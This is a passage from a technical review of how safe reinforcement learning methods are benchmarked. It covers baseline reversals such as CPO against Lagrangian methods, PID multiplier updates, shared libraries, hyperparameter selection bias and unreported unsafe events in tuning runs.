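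The code may also differ from the original. A name such as "PPO-Lagrangian" covers many implementations. Ray and colleagues built theirs on a version of PPO that stops an update early once the policy has changed too much, instead of using the other safeguards common in PPO implementations. Other teams use different networks, different estimates of future cost or a different rule for the multiplier. Some implementations omit a component of the original method, as happened with CPO in 2019.

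Training length also differs between papers. Ray and colleagues trained the four-legged Doggo robot for 100 million steps, while a later paper used 40 million on one of the same tasks. Shorter training favors methods that learn quickly over those that learn slowly but end up performing better.

Finally, a comparison may leave out the strongest competing method. Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods, a large number for this field. But they left out several of the methods most similar to SB-TRPO, which alternate between raising reward and lowering cost, because their inventors had not published the code.

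### The CPO reversal

The best-documented baseline result that did not hold up comes from the 2017 paper that introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO). Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method they had implemented themselves and reported that CPO kept closer to the cost limit. They judged this largely from learning curves, preferring the method whose cost rose above the limit less often and by smaller amounts.

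Two years later, Joshua Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, was one of the three researchers who released Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues ran CPO on its 18 constrained tasks, together with PPO and TRPO in their ordinary and Lagrangian forms. To average over tasks of different difficulty, they divided each score by the score of unconstrained PPO on the same task. For violations of the limit, they used only the part of the cost above 25:

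normalised violation = max(0, J_C − 25) / (J_C of unconstrained PPO − 25)

A value of 0 means the policy stays within the limit, and 1 means it exceeds the limit by as much as a policy trained without regard for safety.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
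| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Suppose unconstrained PPO has a cost of 100 on a task where the limit is 25. At these average values, CPO would have a cost of about 69, PPO-Lagrangian 27 and TRPO-Lagrangian 26. Ray and colleagues wrote that CPO failed to fully satisfy the constraint on virtually all of the tasks, whereas Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints". They said this contradicted the 2017 result.

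CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, so whether it did worse depends on the ranking rule. Ray and colleagues ranked every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that respects it, so extra return could not make up for a violation. Someone willing to accept more constraint violation for more reward could reasonably see CPO as a different compromise. But CPO was promoted as a method that satisfies the constraint, and by that standard the result is clearly bad.

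The averages also hide large differences between robots. With the simple Point robot, CPO matched the return of unconstrained PPO and had 35% of its excess cost. With Doggo, a legged robot, CPO had 1.065 times PPO's excess cost and little more than half its return. The Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit with Doggo but learned almost nothing useful, and a robot that barely does its task has few opportunities to enter a hazard. Their normalised returns were 0.054 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.0 for PPO-Lagrangian.

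Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's poor results to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than those previously used to test it. Such errors plausibly hurt CPO more than Lagrangian methods. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its multiplier while the measured cost is above the limit, whatever the cause, so it eventually corrects a persistent error. CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, using a local estimate of how the cost will change, so it builds up no penalty to offset an estimate that is consistently too optimistic.

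Ray and colleagues give three caveats. They ran only three seeds per task. They tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results do not show the best that each type of algorithm can do. They also left out CPO's failure predictor, a learned component that the 2017 paper used to adjust the cost signal so that the policy was penalised for approaching danger as well as for reaching it. The number of seeds is probably the least serious of these, since the gap is very large and averaged over 54 training runs per method. The missing predictor is more serious because it affected only CPO. The 2019 experiment does not show how much of the gap it would have closed.

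Even so, the reversal is stronger evidence than most comparisons in the field. The team was testing five existing methods rather than promoting a new one, and one of its members had good reason to want CPO to do well. In the 2017 comparison, the incentive was to show that CPO did better. The reversal does not settle whether the earlier Lagrangian baseline was badly made or the earlier tasks were easy enough for CPO's approximations to work.

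### The dispute over PID Lagrangian

With Lagrangian methods back in front, the next step was to improve them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, started from an observation about the usual update of the multiplier:

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + K_I · (J_C − d))

Here K_I is a step size. The rule adds up past violations, so in the language of control engineering it is an integral controller. Such controllers react late. The multiplier keeps growing until the cost has fallen back to the limit, by which time it is too large, and the cost swings below the limit and later above it again. Stooke and colleagues added the other two terms of a PID controller:

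λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

Δ is the current violation J_C − d, I is the running sum of violations (never allowed below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The Δ term responds immediately to a violation, and the ∂ term responds while the cost is still rising towards the limit.

The central comparison by Stooke and colleagues is better than most. Setting K_P and K_D to zero turns their new method into the old one, so they ran both in the same code with the same network. They also varied K_I over several orders of magnitude for both methods, with four runs per setting. On a Doggo task with a cost limit of 50, adding the proportional term produced combinations of high return and low total violation that the old method did not reach at any K_I tested. This advantage disappeared when K_I was very large, because the integral term then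 dominated.

Their other claim, a new state of the art compared with the 2019 results, is weaker. Stooke and colleagues used a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations, while Ray and colleagues did not. They also used new code and set the limit on that task at twice the 25 used in 2019. The old results there were also easy to beat, since PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 with Doggo. The experiment with K_P set to zero shows that the proportional term helps, but the comparison across papers cannot separate its contribution from the effects of the other differences.

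Sootla and colleagues then tried PID Lagrangian as a baseline for Sauté. They reported no significant difference from TRPO-Lagrangian "even after significant tuning efforts". Besides the simulated car, on which PID Lagrangian had the lower mean cost but a worse 99% quantile, they tested a robot arm and the Point robot:

| Task | Budget | PID Lagrangian, mean cost | TRPO-Lagrangian, mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
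| Robot arm | 10 | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| Point | 20 | 18.24 | 19.21 |

PID Lagrangian performed slightly better, but no Lagrangian method converged on the arm task. PID Lagrangian's 99% quantile was again worse for the Point robot (59.78 against 55.05).

The results from Sootla and colleagues only weakly refute the claim by Stooke and colleagues that PID control reduces violations and swings during training, mainly on tasks where the old rule for updating the multiplier oscillates badly. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the PID version made training somewhat more stable, and their navigation tasks tested the claim poorly because the loose budget left little for any multiplier to correct. Controller settings also transfer poorly between tasks. Stooke and colleagues showed that multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the controller's settings by ten, and proposed a rescaling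 to remove that dependence.

Better evidence comes from a team that used both versions as baselines for its own method. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, combined each update rule with four training algorithms on two tasks. The PID rule had a lower average cost during training than the old rule in all eight comparisons. The gap ranged from negligible (40.3 against 40.8) to substantial (30.9 against 43.7), and the spreads often overlapped. If the two rules were equally good and the comparisons independent, the PID rule would have the lower cost in all eight by chance once in 256 times. Overall, the PID terms most likely reduce violations during training, by an amount that varies greatly with the task, and the final policies may differ little on easy tasks.

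Zhang and colleagues had their own candidate, which estimates from recent costs how strongly outside disturbances are pushing the cost up or down and adjusts the multiplier to cancel the effect. It also begins with a lenient target that tightens gradually to the real limit. In their main results it had a lower average cost than both older rules in all eight comparisons. How large the improvement looks, however, depends on which run of the baseline one divides by. For a racing car that must reach a series of goals, one table gives TRPO-Lagrangian an average cost of 43.67 and another gives it 61.53. With the new method's figure from the same table, the reduction is 50% in the first case and 69% in the second:

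1 − 22.02 / 43.67 ≈ 50% and 1 − 18.95 / 61.53 ≈ 69%

The two baseline figures are within one standard deviation of each other (21.56), so different seeds could account for the gap.

### GUARD and SB-TRPO on Lagrangian methods

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to make the comparison fairer by rebuilding seven safe methods on top of TRPO, with the same small network, the same learning rate and a target cost of zero. They separately tuned settings that exist in only one method, such as the multiplier's learning rate. They also prepared 72 test suites with robots ranging from a drone to a walking humanoid. They sorted the methods into Lagrangian methods, relatives of CPO, and hierarchical methods, which add a safety layer to correct the policy's individual actions.

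Zhao and colleagues rank Lagrangian methods as the safest, followed by the CPO family and then hierarchical methods, but a few pages earlier they write that hierarchical methods reduce cost better than the other two. The two statements rest on different selections of tasks. The ranking averages four test suites, chosen to cover simple and complex robots and both static and pursuing hazards, and the hierarchical methods worked only with simple robots. With robot arms, hierarchical methods did well on both reward and safety, while Lagrangian methods struggled to earn any reward, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to choosing a method for a robot arm.

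Two features of the experiment also count against the hierarchical methods. To collect data for the safety layer, they ran without a safety constraint for the first third of training, which raises their cost over training as a whole. Each family's score is also the average of its members' scores, so a weak member lowers it. The Lagrangian family also has a weak member, an interior-point method that did worst in the family on both reward and safety.

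Testing every safety mechanism on TRPO usefully shows what each one adds to that algorithm, but it can also change the method being tested. The original safety layer, for example, worked with DDPG, which reuses old experience, while TRPO does not. A method's inventors could fairly object that the program under test is not the one they published.

In 2025 Wagner and colleagues gave a much less favourable account of one Lagrangian method. PPO-Lagrangian, they wrote, "often collapses to poor reward, poor safety, or both". They too set the limit to zero, but took the rival methods from SafePO, the library that accompanies Safety-Gymnasium, with its default settings. Their results on the two hardest Goal tasks include these:

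| Method | Point: return | Point: cost | Car: return | Car: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | −0.89 | 13 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.29 | 16 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | −2.3 | 17 | −0.79 | 23 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 2.1 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 2.6 | 54 |

On these tasks the collapse affects safety only. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return of the five, and more than twice the cost of SB-TRPO.

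The conflict with Zhao and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they tested TRPO-Lagrangian. In Wagner and colleagues' experiments, that method had a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks. Its return was also low, which matches Zhao and colleagues' remark that Lagrangian methods give up reward for safety. Zhang and colleagues also measured lower costs on both of their tasks when the base algorithm was TRPO rather than PPO, although the results varied widely. In 2019 the two methods had performed almost equally. A paper that beats only PPO-Lagrangian may therefore have beaten the weaker of the two standard Lagrangian baselines.

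The change in CPO's results is harder to explain. In 2019, CPO had higher return and higher cost than the Lagrangian methods, but Wagner and colleagues found that both were lower. Its cost was below that of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks, and its return was negative on five. The cost limit is a likely explanation. When CPO's current policy is over the limit and no nearby policy would satisfy it, the algorithm updates the policy only to reduce cost. With a limit of zero on a hard task, it can spend most of its training this way. Wagner and colleagues measured the direction of CPO's updates on one task and found that most of them were at right angles to the direction that would improve reward or pointed away from it.

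But Zhao and colleagues also used a limit of zero, and they describe CPO much as it was described in 2019, with high reward and weak safety on complex robots. So the limit can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also differ in their robots, tasks and code, and nobody has swapped these one at a time to find out which is responsible.

### PPO-Lagrangian in four papers

The most direct check on baselines would be to look up one method on one task in several papers and see whether the scores agree. For PPO-Lagrangian, probably the most common baseline of all, the main results of four papers do not permit it. They use different robots, levels and limits, and two of them show return only as curves. The nearest figures are these:

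| Paper | Task | Code | Steps | Limit | Seeds | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | nine level-2 tasks, averaged | own | 10 million (Doggo 100 million) | 25 | 3 | 13% of unconstrained PPO | exceeds limit by 1.9% of PPO's excess |
| Stooke and colleagues | Doggo Button, level 1 | own | 40 million | 200 | 4 | curve | curve, oscillating around the limit |
| Wagner and colleagues | Car Goal, level 2 | SafePO | 20 million | 0 | 5 | 2.6 ± 2.5 | 54 ± 29 |
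| Zhang and colleagues | Racecar Goal | OmniSafe | not in main text | about 25 | 5 | curve | 54.2 ± 21.0 |

(The limit in the last row is an inference. Average cost minus average excess over the limit can never be larger than the limit itself, and in the results of Zhang and colleagues that difference reaches 24.2, which fits the customary 25.)

The last two rows both show a cost of 54 by coincidence. Wagner and colleagues measured cost at the end of training, while Zhang and colleagues averaged it over all of training, including the early period when the policy is close to random. That difference alone could account for much of the excess in the last row. The oscillation in the second row is unsurprising, since Stooke and colleagues chose the task to illustrate it.

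The gap between the first and third rows is more troubling. In 2019 PPO-Lagrangian stayed near its limit on the level-2 tasks. Even if unconstrained PPO had a cost of 300, an excess of 1.9% would amount to

0.019 × (300 − 25) ≈ 5

and the cost would be about 30. In SafePO the same method had a cost of 54 on one such task and 42 on another. The obvious differences in the settings point the wrong way. A limit of zero should have produced a lower cost than a limit of 25, and training for 20 million steps should have given the multiplier more time to act than 10 million. The difficulty level is the same.

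The remaining possible explanations for the gap are differences in code, settings and simulator. Ray and colleagues used a network with two layers of 256 units and tuned it by hand, whereas SafePO's default has two layers of 64. The Car robot changed slightly when Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym. The multiplier may also start too low or grow too slowly under SafePO's defaults. Wagner and colleagues note that with a limit of zero the multiplier can only increase, which makes the outcome very sensitive to its starting value. An average over nine tasks can hide a bad result on one of them, so some of the gap may come from the choice of task. These differences don't make either figure wrong, but a new method with a cost of 35 and a decent return would look like a clear advance over the SafePO baseline and a failure against the 2019 one.

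### Benchmarks with their own entrant

Some benchmark papers compare existing methods with a new one they propose, although benchmarks are supposed to be neutral. SafeRL-Kit, a library that Linrui Zhang and colleagues released in 2022, contains five safe methods, including exact penalty optimisation, which the group proposed in the same paper. At the 2023 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, the group published a comparative evaluation of existing methods that also introduced a new one, the unrolling safety layer. This layer repeatedly nudges the policy's chosen action in the direction that lowers predicted future cost.

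It is understandable that researchers who build a benchmark also propose their own method, because running every existing method on the same tasks shows them which failures to fix. They also have some reason to implement the competing methods properly, since others will use the library and may notice mistakes. But they choose the tasks, the competing methods and the measures of success while already knowing how their own method behaves. Readers are also likely to trust a table in a benchmark paper more than the same table in a paper that openly promotes a method.

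Zhao and colleagues independently retested the unrolling safety layer as part of their comparison. It earned satisfactory rewards on every task but learned only mediocre safety, with particular trouble when the robot had to follow moving targets. The retest was not an exact replication, because they added the layer to TRPO and used different robots and tasks, but it suggests that the method's merits depend on conditions its inventors had chosen.

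Other benchmark papers, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, compare only methods developed by other groups. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on nine planning problems from industry, such as deciding when to switch power stations on and off, or how to blend raw materials into a product that meets its specification. Their stated aim is to find out where existing algorithms fail, without proposing new ones. They report that some of the problems were manageable, while others exposed fundamental limitations in the algorithms.

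Benchmark creators who don't enter a method of their own lack the main motive for using weak baselines, but they still have a smaller one. A new benchmark is more interesting if existing methods do badly on it, so its creators have little reason to spend weeks improving those methods' scores. A poor result on a new benchmark may mean that the problem is hard or that nobody has yet tuned the methods for it, and the first paper on the benchmark rarely shows which.

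### What shared libraries solve

Many recent papers now take the rival methods from a shared library instead of writing their own versions. The library is most often SafePO or OmniSafe, a larger collection whose algorithms and environments all use the same interface. Ramanujam and colleagues connected nine new industrial problems to OmniSafe and ran its algorithms on them without having to program any of the algorithms. Zhang and colleagues used OmniSafe to compare three multiplier rules in four training algorithms, for a total of 12 methods. Two members of Zhang's team, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, had helped build OmniSafe.

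Using baselines from a shared library solves several of the problems that arise when researchers write their own. Researchers proposing a new method no longer write the baseline's code, so they can't leave out a component by accident. The baseline also has the same network and the same way of counting costs as the new method, provided that the new method is built in the same library. Other researchers can inspect the code, and many users are more likely to find an error than one team in a hurry. A second team can also repeat the comparison with little effort.

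Users of a library must still choose the conditions of the comparison, which include the cost limit, the length of training, the tasks and when to measure cost. Default settings that work with a cost limit of 25, for example, may not work with the limit of zero that Wagner and colleagues chose, and most of the rival methods were designed for positive limits. Wagner and colleagues also tried a limit of 15 for the rival methods, which made them less safe and brought little extra reward on the easier tasks.

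Using a standard library also does not equalise tuning effort. The library's developers chose its defaults with other tasks in mind, while the inventors of the new method set its parameters for the tasks being tested. Even when every baseline comes from a standard library with standard settings, the comparison can still be between a tuned method and untuned ones. Many readers will take "standard settings" as a guarantee of fairness.

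Shared libraries also bring a new risk. When each team wrote its own CPO, the mistakes differed from paper to paper, but a mistake in a shared library affects every paper that uses it. Those papers can then report matching results because they share the mistake. Comparing libraries would expose such mistakes. Sootla and colleagues did a small check of this kind when they repeated some of their experiments, which used code released by Ray and colleagues, with a different library and saw no drastic differences. The conflicting results for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian suggest that the field needs larger checks. A simple check that would take almost no work is to run each baseline, before changing any settings, on a task for which the library's developers have published a score, and report both scores.

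## Hyperparameter tuning and the choice of cost limit

Two teams that run the same library code on the same task can report different results, because each chooses its own cost limit and hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training). Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 24 hyperparameters in PPO alone, and a Lagrangian method adds several more to control its multiplier.

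### What the multiplier's settings do

Gradient ascent, the plain rule for updating the multiplier λ, changes λ by η(J_C − d) at each update, so it needs a step size η and a starting value for λ. The PID rule has three step sizes, called gains. K_I multiplies the running sum of violations and serves the same purpose as η, K_P multiplies the current violation, and K_D multiplies the increase in cost when the cost is rising.

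The multiplier's starting value affects how much weight the policy update first gives to cost. Stooke and colleagues divide the update by 1 + λ to keep its size steady, so cost gets a share λ/(1 + λ) of the total weight. That share is 50% at λ = 1, 91% at λ = 10 and 99% at λ = 100. A policy that starts at 99% may become so cautious that it never learns the task. With a very low starting value, the policy may violate the limit for a long time before the penalty grows large enough to prevent it. *CSPO* (2026) reports both problems for PPO-Lagrangian. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in OmniSafe's documentation, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the starting value and the step size, and that users often struggle to find a compromise.

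Baselines listed as PPO-Lagrangian in results tables can differ widely in their initial multiplier λ and its learning rate η. Spoor and colleagues start λ at 1 with η = 0.035, while the baseline in *RECREG* (2026) starts it at 10 or 100 with η = 0.01. If the cost limit is 25 and the policy has already learned to incur no cost, λ falls by 0.25 per update with η = 0.01, so it takes about 400 updates to get from 100 to 1.

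The step size involves a similar compromise. When Stooke and colleagues raised the step size, K_I, on a Doggo task, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and finally vanished, but returns fell too. At the high setting of 0.1, the penalty jumped between its extremes from one update to the next. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such jumps. For a fixed policy with mean cost c and cost limit d, the best multiplier λ minimises λ(d − c). This expression is linear in λ, so the best multiplier is zero if c is below d and the largest allowed value if c is above it. A tiny change in cost can therefore move the best multiplier from zero to its maximum, even when the cost estimate is exact. A small step size avoids the jump by changing the multiplier slowly, but the policy then spends more time over the limit.

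### Eight tasks at two cost limits

Spoor and colleagues measured how much the outcome depends on these choices by training PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the Point robot navigates (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), and in the other four, a simulated walker runs as fast as it can under a speed limit.

They first trained policies with fixed multipliers and no update rule, using 25 values between 0.1 and 10 for each task and ten seeds for each value. They then plotted average return against average cost to estimate the best return available at each level of cost. The shape of the curve differs widely between tasks. On Circle, return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then levels off. On Button, the curve is nearly straight. For the hopping robot, it is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. Where the curve is steep, a slightly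 stricter limit greatly reduces the best available return, so a limit of 25 can be much more demanding on one task than on another.

Next they compared three ways of setting the multiplier: a fixed value chosen for each limit from these curves, gradient ascent, and the PID rule. Each method had two limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for running, again with ten seeds. The whole study came to

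8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs

and about 57,000 processor core-hours. The winner on each task is the method with the highest return among those whose mean cost is within the limit.

| Task | Limits | Winner at the lower limit | Winner at the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10, 25 | fixed | PID |
| Goal | 10, 25 | gradient ascent | none feasible |
| Button | 10, 25 | gradient ascent | PID |
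| Push | 10, 25 | gradient ascent | PID |
| Hopper | 25, 400 | gradient ascent | PID |
| Walker2d | 25, 400 | gradient ascent | gradient ascent |
| HalfCheetah | 25, 400 | PID | fixed |
| Ant | 25, 400 | PID | gradient ascent |

Gradient ascent won seven of the 16 comparisons, PID six and the fixed multiplier two. On Goal with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit, with mean costs of 25.48 (fixed), 25.52 (gradient ascent) and 30.84 (PID). Only Walker2d had the same winner at both limits.

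On the four navigation tasks, gradient ascent wins three and PID none at a cost limit of 10, but PID wins three and gradient ascent none at a limit of 25. A paper could honestly report the results at only one of these limits, and its readers would have no way of knowing about the opposite result at the other. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several limits. They list suitable limits for each of eight tasks, and the customary 25 is not on the list for any of them.

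Some of the changes in which method wins may be due to chance. On Push, PID had the highest return at both limits, but it lost at the lower limit because its mean cost of 10.68 was too high. Gradient ascent failed at the higher limit with a mean cost of 25.35. Both exceeded the limit by less than one standard error. The result on Button at the lower limit is more reliable, because PID's mean cost of 15.56 was about four standard errors too high. The study therefore gives good evidence that no method wins in every setting, but weaker evidence about which method wins on a particular task.

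### A PID controller with one configuration

Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that their study also has a tuning problem. They ran the PID rule in only one configuration, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, because that configuration is the most common in practice.

With these gains the PID rule is hardly a PID rule. K_D = 0 removes the reaction to rising cost. Because K_P equals K_I, the proportional term adds only as much as the latest violation already contributes to the running sum, which soon becomes negligible. What remains is close to plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.0001 instead of 0.035, or 350 times slower if the code applies both rules exactly as written. (OmniSafe passes the plain rule's gradient through an optimiser, which can change the size of the step.)

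On Goal, the PID controller appears to respond too slowly. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the mean cost under gradient ascent from 25.5 to 9.1, but under PID only from 30.8 to 27.5. In one of their own experiments on this task, also with a limit of 25, Stooke and colleagues used a K_P a thousand times larger and a K_I ten times larger than the study did. The study therefore can't settle whether PID control reduces violations, because it didn't include a well-tuned PID controller.

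By contrast, choosing the fixed multiplier took 250 training runs per task, yet its cost still exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 comparisons. On Circle, it ended with a mean cost of 4.75, well below the limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these deviations to smoothing the curves they used to choose the values. Results also varied widely between seeds, which makes any choice based on measured averages unreliable.

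### The best of twenty tries

Trying many settings and keeping the best can improve a method's results. The search may find settings that really are better, but it also favours settings whose test runs happened to go well, and that part of the gain disappears when someone repeats the experiment.

A simple case shows how large this selection bias can be. If k configurations are equally good, and each measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, then the best measured score exceeds the true score on average by σ times the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. The bias is therefore 1.16σ for five configurations, 1.54σ for ten, 1.87σ for 20 and 2.51σ for 100.

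Now take two methods that are in fact identical, each with a true return of 20 and a standard deviation of 3 between seeds. Averaged over five seeds, the noise is σ = 3/√5 = 1.34. The researchers run the baseline once, with default settings, and on average measure 20. They try 20 configurations of their own method and report the best, which on average comes to

20 + 1.87 × 1.34 ≈ 22.5

That is an improvement of 12.5% where no difference exists.

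For safety the effect can be worse, because a limit turns a small error into a pass or a fail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends including the cost limit in the choice of settings, so that a configuration with a high return but too much cost is not selected. This is sensible, but it moves the selection bias into the cost figure. Suppose that every configuration of both methods has a true mean cost of 30, against a limit of 25, and that costs vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 8. With five seeds, a single configuration will appear to satisfy the limit about 8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 does so is

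1 − 0.919²⁰ ≈ 82%

The paper would then probably report that the new method satisfies the constraint and the baseline violates it, although the true cost of both is 20% above the limit.

Retraining the chosen configuration with fresh seeds and reporting only those runs removes this bias. Reinforcement learning has no better general safeguard. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that it isn't obvious how to apply cross-validation, the usual method for choosing settings elsewhere in machine learning.

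Results from real training runs can be far from normally distributed. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned PPO with DEHB, an automatic search tool, on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that must swing itself up. Lower scores are better, and an agent that never succeeds scores 500. With five tuning seeds, the best configurations averaged 79 on those seeds but 465 on ten new ones, so settings that looked excellent failed almost completely. Random search scored 117 on the new seeds. Tuning on more seeds helped only up to a point. Eimer and colleagues add that it is unfair to compare a method's results on its tuning seeds with baseline results on new seeds, and that researchers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning and which for testing.

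### Equal opportunity for the baseline

Fresh seeds remove the luck from the comparison, but the new method still benefits from settings chosen for the task. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) tuned their method for a simulated maze but ran the OmniSafe baselines with default settings, and they warn that the baselines might underperform as a result. Only their method consistently reached the goal safely in the mazes with two and three rooms, though the untuned PID-Lagrangian baselines did better in the one-room maze. Training the other algorithms for five times as long didn't help much. Girstl and colleagues suspect that many of the baselines explored too little, whereas their own method took a random action a quarter of the time. But the amount of exploration usually depends on a hyperparameter, so tuning the baselines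 might have closed the gap.

Eimer and colleagues propose giving every method the same tuning budget and search space. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) describes a thorough version for control tasks. Each method gets 30 trials of 20 seeds each, and on most tasks the final comparison uses 100 new training runs. If each run took 23 core-hours, as in Spoor and colleagues' study, the 600 tuning runs would take 13,800 core-hours for one method on one task, or about a quarter of the computing time for that entire study. Stopping poor trials early saves some of that time, and far smaller budgets can be enough. Eimer and colleagues found that DEHB generally matched or beat hand-tuned settings with 16 or 64 runs, even where the original researchers had used 810.

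A baseline's training cost limit is also worth tuning. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried several learning rates, cost limits and safety parameters for every baseline and listed every configuration. It found that setting the cost limit too low could reduce performance without making the policy any safer, which is a reason to be cautious about comparisons that train every baseline with a limit of zero.

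Equal tuning budgets still favour methods that gain more from tuning. Adkins and colleagues measure this gain as hyperparameter sensitivity, which is the average score with settings tuned for each task minus the average score with the best single configuration for all tasks. Suppose configuration A scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks, and B scores 0.6 and 0.7. Tuning for each task gives an average of (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. The best single configuration is B, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

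One study measured the hyperparameter sensitivity of PPO and six variants that rescale its inputs or learning signals. It tested 625 configurations on five simulated walking and swimming robots with 200 seeds, for a total of over 4.3 million runs. No variant clearly improved the tuned score while reducing sensitivity, and two raised sensitivity by more than they raised the score. Whether one of these two outperformed plain PPO depended on how many hyperparameters were tuned for each task. The experiments had no safety constraint, and adding a Lagrange multiplier to enforce one would give each method more hyperparameters to which it could be sensitive.

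Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on recorded data, have started to report performance as a function of the tuning budget. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) gives an example in which the preferred algorithm changes once the budget reaches eight trial evaluations. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so that researchers can't widen the search for a difficult task without disclosing it. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach and reports 65% success for a single, arbitrarily chosen configuration of its method, against 53% for the best baseline tuned for the task. Such a comparison is far more informative than the usual claim of robustness to hyperparameters. *Seeing Before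 Colliding* (2026), for instance, bases its claim of robustness to one learning rate on a sweep with one seed on one driving task.

### Automatic tuning

A method that tunes itself would make much of this unnecessary. *Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati et al., 2024) presents one that adjusts two settings during training, the amount of exploration and the safety threshold (a bound on the estimated risk of a future violation). After each policy update, the algorithm calculates how slightly different settings would have changed the updated policy's performance, then adjusts the settings in the direction that would have improved it.

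On three of five simulated tasks, the method violated the constraints less often than three tuned baselines. On one of these, its violation rate was 0.20 and theirs were 0.69 or higher. On a circling task, it did worse than the basic Lagrangian version (0.31 against 0.10). The method also still depends on manual tuning, because Honari and colleagues gave it the starting multipliers they had tuned for one of the baselines. These multipliers ranged from 10 to 1,000 depending on the task.

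A more basic objection is that a safety threshold should come from outside the training process. If an operator can accept one collision in a thousand trips, an algorithm that moves the threshold to improve overall performance is solving a different problem. Automatic tuning is easier to defend when it changes only the means of meeting a fixed limit. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tune a multiplier in this way after training, while the policy's network stays unchanged. The multiplier rises or falls after each episode depending on whether the cost exceeded the user's budget. They set the multiplier's upper bound by a fixed rule on training tasks and test on different tasks. With the adjustment, average cost was lower in all five environments and return was lower in four. They state that the method does not guarantee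 that the budget is met.

### Unsafe events in discarded runs

Unreported tuning hides computing time in most of machine learning, and in safe reinforcement learning it also hides unsafe events. A paper that claims safety during training usually cites the cost accumulated in the runs it reports and leaves out the runs used to choose the settings.

Tuning can easily involve more unsafe steps than the reported runs, and the published cost rate doesn't include them. At a cost rate of 0.025, five reported seeds of ten million steps each contain 1.25 million unsafe steps. If the researchers first tried 20 configurations with five seeds each, the tuning runs contain another 25 million, assuming every configuration kept to the limit. The true number is probably higher, since many configurations were likely discarded for exceeding it.

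*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an idea of what such runs look like. Its method, CAP, adjusts a penalty weight κ during training. On a running task with a speed limit, fewer than two of its 100 training episodes violated the limit. With κ fixed at 0 or 0.1, the method had high costs and many violations, and with κ fixed at 10 it often failed to learn the task. The fixed settings were tested to show the value of adjusting κ, but someone choosing a fixed κ by trial and error on a real robot would have gone through similar runs before finding a good value. A paper reporting only the last run would show an almost clean record. Comparisons of final runs therefore miss the safety advantage of a method that needs no such search.

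The missing figure would be simple to report because training software already logs the cost of every run. A paper could state the total number of unsafe steps across all its runs, including the discarded ones, for the new method and for each baseline.

### Tuning in simulation

Tuning takes place in a simulator, where a violation harms nobody. Many teams also train in simulation and claim only that the final policy is safe. For that claim, unsafe steps during tuning or training don't matter.

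The reply works less well for papers that claim safe exploration. Safety during training is valuable only if some training will happen on a physical machine. If the simulator is accurate enough to choose the settings, a critic can ask why the team doesn't train the policy there too. The best response is that choosing a step size requires less accuracy than learning a policy, so a rough simulator may be good enough only for choosing the step size.

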